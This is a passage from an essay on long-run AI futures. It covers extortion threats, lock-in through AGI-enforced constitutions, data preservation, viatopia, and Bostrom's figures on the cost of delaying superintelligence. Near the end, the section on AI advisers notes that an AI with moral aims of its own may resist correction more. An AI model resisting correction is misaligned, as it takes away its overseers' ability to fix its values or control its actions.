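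Threats could do more damage than any of these problems. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, she uses the resources for things he thinks worthless. Either way, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to people who are.

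Carrying out even a few threats could cancel out nearly everything good. If people spend 99% of resources on good things and 1% on carrying out threats, and each unit of bad cancels out 99 units of good, the total is 0.99 − 0.01 × 99 = 0, no better than extinction. The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough judgements of whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future.

| How the moral view measures value | If nobody carries out threats | If people carry out some threats |
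|---|---|---|
| Up to a ceiling, after subtracting bad things from good ones | Likely | Likely, unless bad things weigh much more heavily |
| Up to a ceiling, with good and bad things counted separately | Likely | Unlikely, and the future may be no better than extinction |
| Without a ceiling | Unlikely, unless the view combines unusually well with others | The same, or worse if bad things weigh heavily |

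They say they haven't studied threats in depth. There is little public research on threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them. So trade is a good reason to reject the assumption that a divided society must lose nearly everything, but nobody has shown how to get the benefits of trade without making extortion easier.

### How an early choice could last

If a society makes bad choices at first, it might correct them later. Past empires fell, and many of their laws and beliefs disappeared with them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that the effects of future choices could last much longer. Society could settle into one state, as a roulette ball settles into one slot after moving unpredictably for a while. Societies have kept changing largely because rulers die, children grow up with different values, and inventions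 or foreign rivals upset existing arrangements. Advanced AI could remove all of these causes.

A government that wanted to preserve a constitution forever could train an AGI to understand and enforce it. It could make sure that every military and police robot obeyed the constitution and stopped anyone from building robots that didn't. It could also store copies of the AGI in many places, and periodically restart the original to check whether later versions still interpreted the constitution the same way. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, provided each could inspect the other's systems.

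Rulers could also preserve their values by copying minds. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the government, police and army with copies of himself. A less brutal society might design its children and AI systems to share its moral beliefs. Everyone would then be content, and nobody would notice the moral mistakes they had inherited.

The first division of space could last too, since the first owners of distant star systems may be able to keep them. Even an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill thinks this could happen soon after an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, because launching small, very fast spacecraft towards every star in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy might take only the energy the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

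A government could make its power permanent in stages. If it can secure itself for ten years, it might use them to prepare for another twenty, and use those to prepare for another forty. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this lock-in escape velocity. Overall, he expects about a third of the variance in how good the future might be to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

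### Whether stored values could survive a billion years

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument relies partly on digital error correction, which stores extra copies of information so that a computer can find and repair damage. One reader objected that, given enough time, errors will get through however many copies there are.

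A reply in the same discussion estimated what it would take to preserve a file for a billion years. A computer could store each bit five times and, once a day, reset any that disagreed with the majority. People could keep five complete sets of the data in different places. If each set had a 0.1% chance of being lost on any given day, and people replaced lost sets within a day, the expected number of days on which all five disappeared together would be

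0.001⁵ × 365 billion = 0.000365

The data would then have about a 99.96% chance of surviving, and would take up 25 times the usual storage. A society that protected all its data this way might fall behind its competitors, but it could protect only its most important files.

This answers the objection for random, independent failures, but a single war could destroy all five sets at once. If such an event had even a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the data would almost certainly be lost long before a billion years were up. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could make such events very unlikely by spreading through space and suppressing rivals, though it might still lose to aliens.

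Storing values perfectly also doesn't ensure that anyone applies them correctly. Another reader imagined a civilisation permanently committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. Its AI finds a convincing argument for a device that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is convincing only because of a flaw in how all of the civilisation's AIs reason, and the device produces something else. A very cautious regime could forbid most of its AIs from doing philosophy, but developing new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. So controlling a civilisation permanently may be harder than storing its values. That is only slightly reassuring, because a regime that lasted a few centuries could still divide up the galaxies and design most of the minds that would live in them.

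### Keeping options open or improving step by step

People could respond by improving the present one step at a time, fixing the problems they can see and checking the results before continuing. The writer Kevin Kelly calls this approach protopia. It doesn't require anyone to agree on a final goal, and it works well when people can reverse their mistakes. It runs into Gaus's problem when the nearest improvement leads away from something better. For example, each new asteroid mine might make everybody richer, but together the mines might give one company more energy and material than the rest of the world combined.

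MacAskill would instead aim for what he calls viatopia, an intermediate state of society from which people could still reach a near-best future. They would not need to know what that future looked like. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes a related proposal that humanity first reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to a very low level, then spend a long time working out what kind of future to pursue, a period he calls the long reflection. He thinks people should be confident of their broad direction before taking irreversible steps, but can act before they have answered every moral question.

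The two strategies are compatible for most decisions. A country can reform its schools or hospitals by trial and error while refusing to sell distant galaxies. They conflict when a step would bring large benefits now but be very hard to undo, as with the ownership of digital minds.

### What people could do now

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists measures of both kinds. MacAskill warns that he hasn't examined them in depth and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

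To prevent anyone from using AI to seize power, governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. They could also buy military AI from several suppliers. New laws and international bodies could expire unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

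Rules for space could start as a clause in a treaty on some other matter, saying that nobody may claim resources beyond the Solar System without international agreement. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little opposition today, because governments consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely. Governments could also agree to rules that take effect only if the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

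Slowing an intelligence explosion would give people more time for all of these decisions. The United States and China might each pledge to limit how many power stations they build each year, and monitor whether the other kept its pledge. Alternatively, one country could build a large enough lead to slow down at the critical moment without being overtaken. That might be easier to arrange, but it would make the winner immensely powerful, which is one of the dangers the delay is meant to reduce.

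Other measures are meant to improve the decisions themselves. Elections could use approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Donors could pay for AI systems to research these questions as soon as the systems are good enough. Developers could build AI advisers that are uncertain about morality, try to find out what is best, and object when a user's aims are selfish. MacAskill doubts that companies will do this, because they want predictable products that don't cause controversy. An AI with moral aims of its own may also resist correction more.

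### What delay costs the living

People who are now old or ill may not live to benefit from a slower transition. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean the loss of about 62 million people. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 if it succeeded. If x is the chance that launching it would kill everyone, launching it immediately gives people more expected years than never doing so if

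(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. That compares acting now with never acting, though. If work on safety is reducing the risk, people may live longer on average by waiting. In his basic model, one person in forty dies each year, so waiting a year is worthwhile only if it makes the launch sufficiently safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, it gives about nine years.

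Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful once an AGI exists and researchers can test the real system. He therefore favours moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models alone don't support any particular policy.

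His figures are a strong objection to a long reflection before superintelligence, like Nesov's thousand-year wait, unless medicine finds another way to stop ageing. They are a much weaker objection to reflection afterwards. Once AI had cured most diseases, people could take centuries to decide what to do with distant galaxies, and hardly anyone would die because of the delay. Even before then, a ban on claiming other star systems would not delay any cures. The hard part would be getting the medical benefits of superintelligence without letting whoever controlled it decide everything else.

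### When caution becomes permanent

To enforce a pause, governments might build a powerful system of surveillance and control, and then keep it. A temporary pause could also last indefinitely without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Even if nobody procrastinated, the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, because others would replace them before they grew old. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but that a single world authority might be able to delay forever.

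Viatopia could harden in the same way. A world government might begin by enforcing a few minimal rules to keep options open, and MacAskill concedes that even minimal moral norms could lead to much more thorough lock-in over time. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much people would learn by waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that a society has a 30% chance of choosing well now and a 60% chance if it reflects for a century first. If its caretaker government has a 0.5% chance each year of making itself permanent and ruining the future, waiting gives

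0.6 × 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.36

which is slightly better than choosing now. If the chance is 1% a year, waiting gives only about 0.22. Rules that expire would help, but only if someone could make the caretakers leave.

Reflection could also make things worse. Wei Dai's doubts about whether people's values correct themselves apply to whole societies as well as to individual supervisors. A society might spend a thousand years refining the arguments for its founding prejudices, with brilliant AI advisers who all share the same blind spot. One precaution is to repeat the reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and AIs review it. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, one participant thought that enough open-minded people with unlimited time and a real desire to get things right would probably not stay wrong forever, but was more pessimistic about people strongly attached to their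 existing views.
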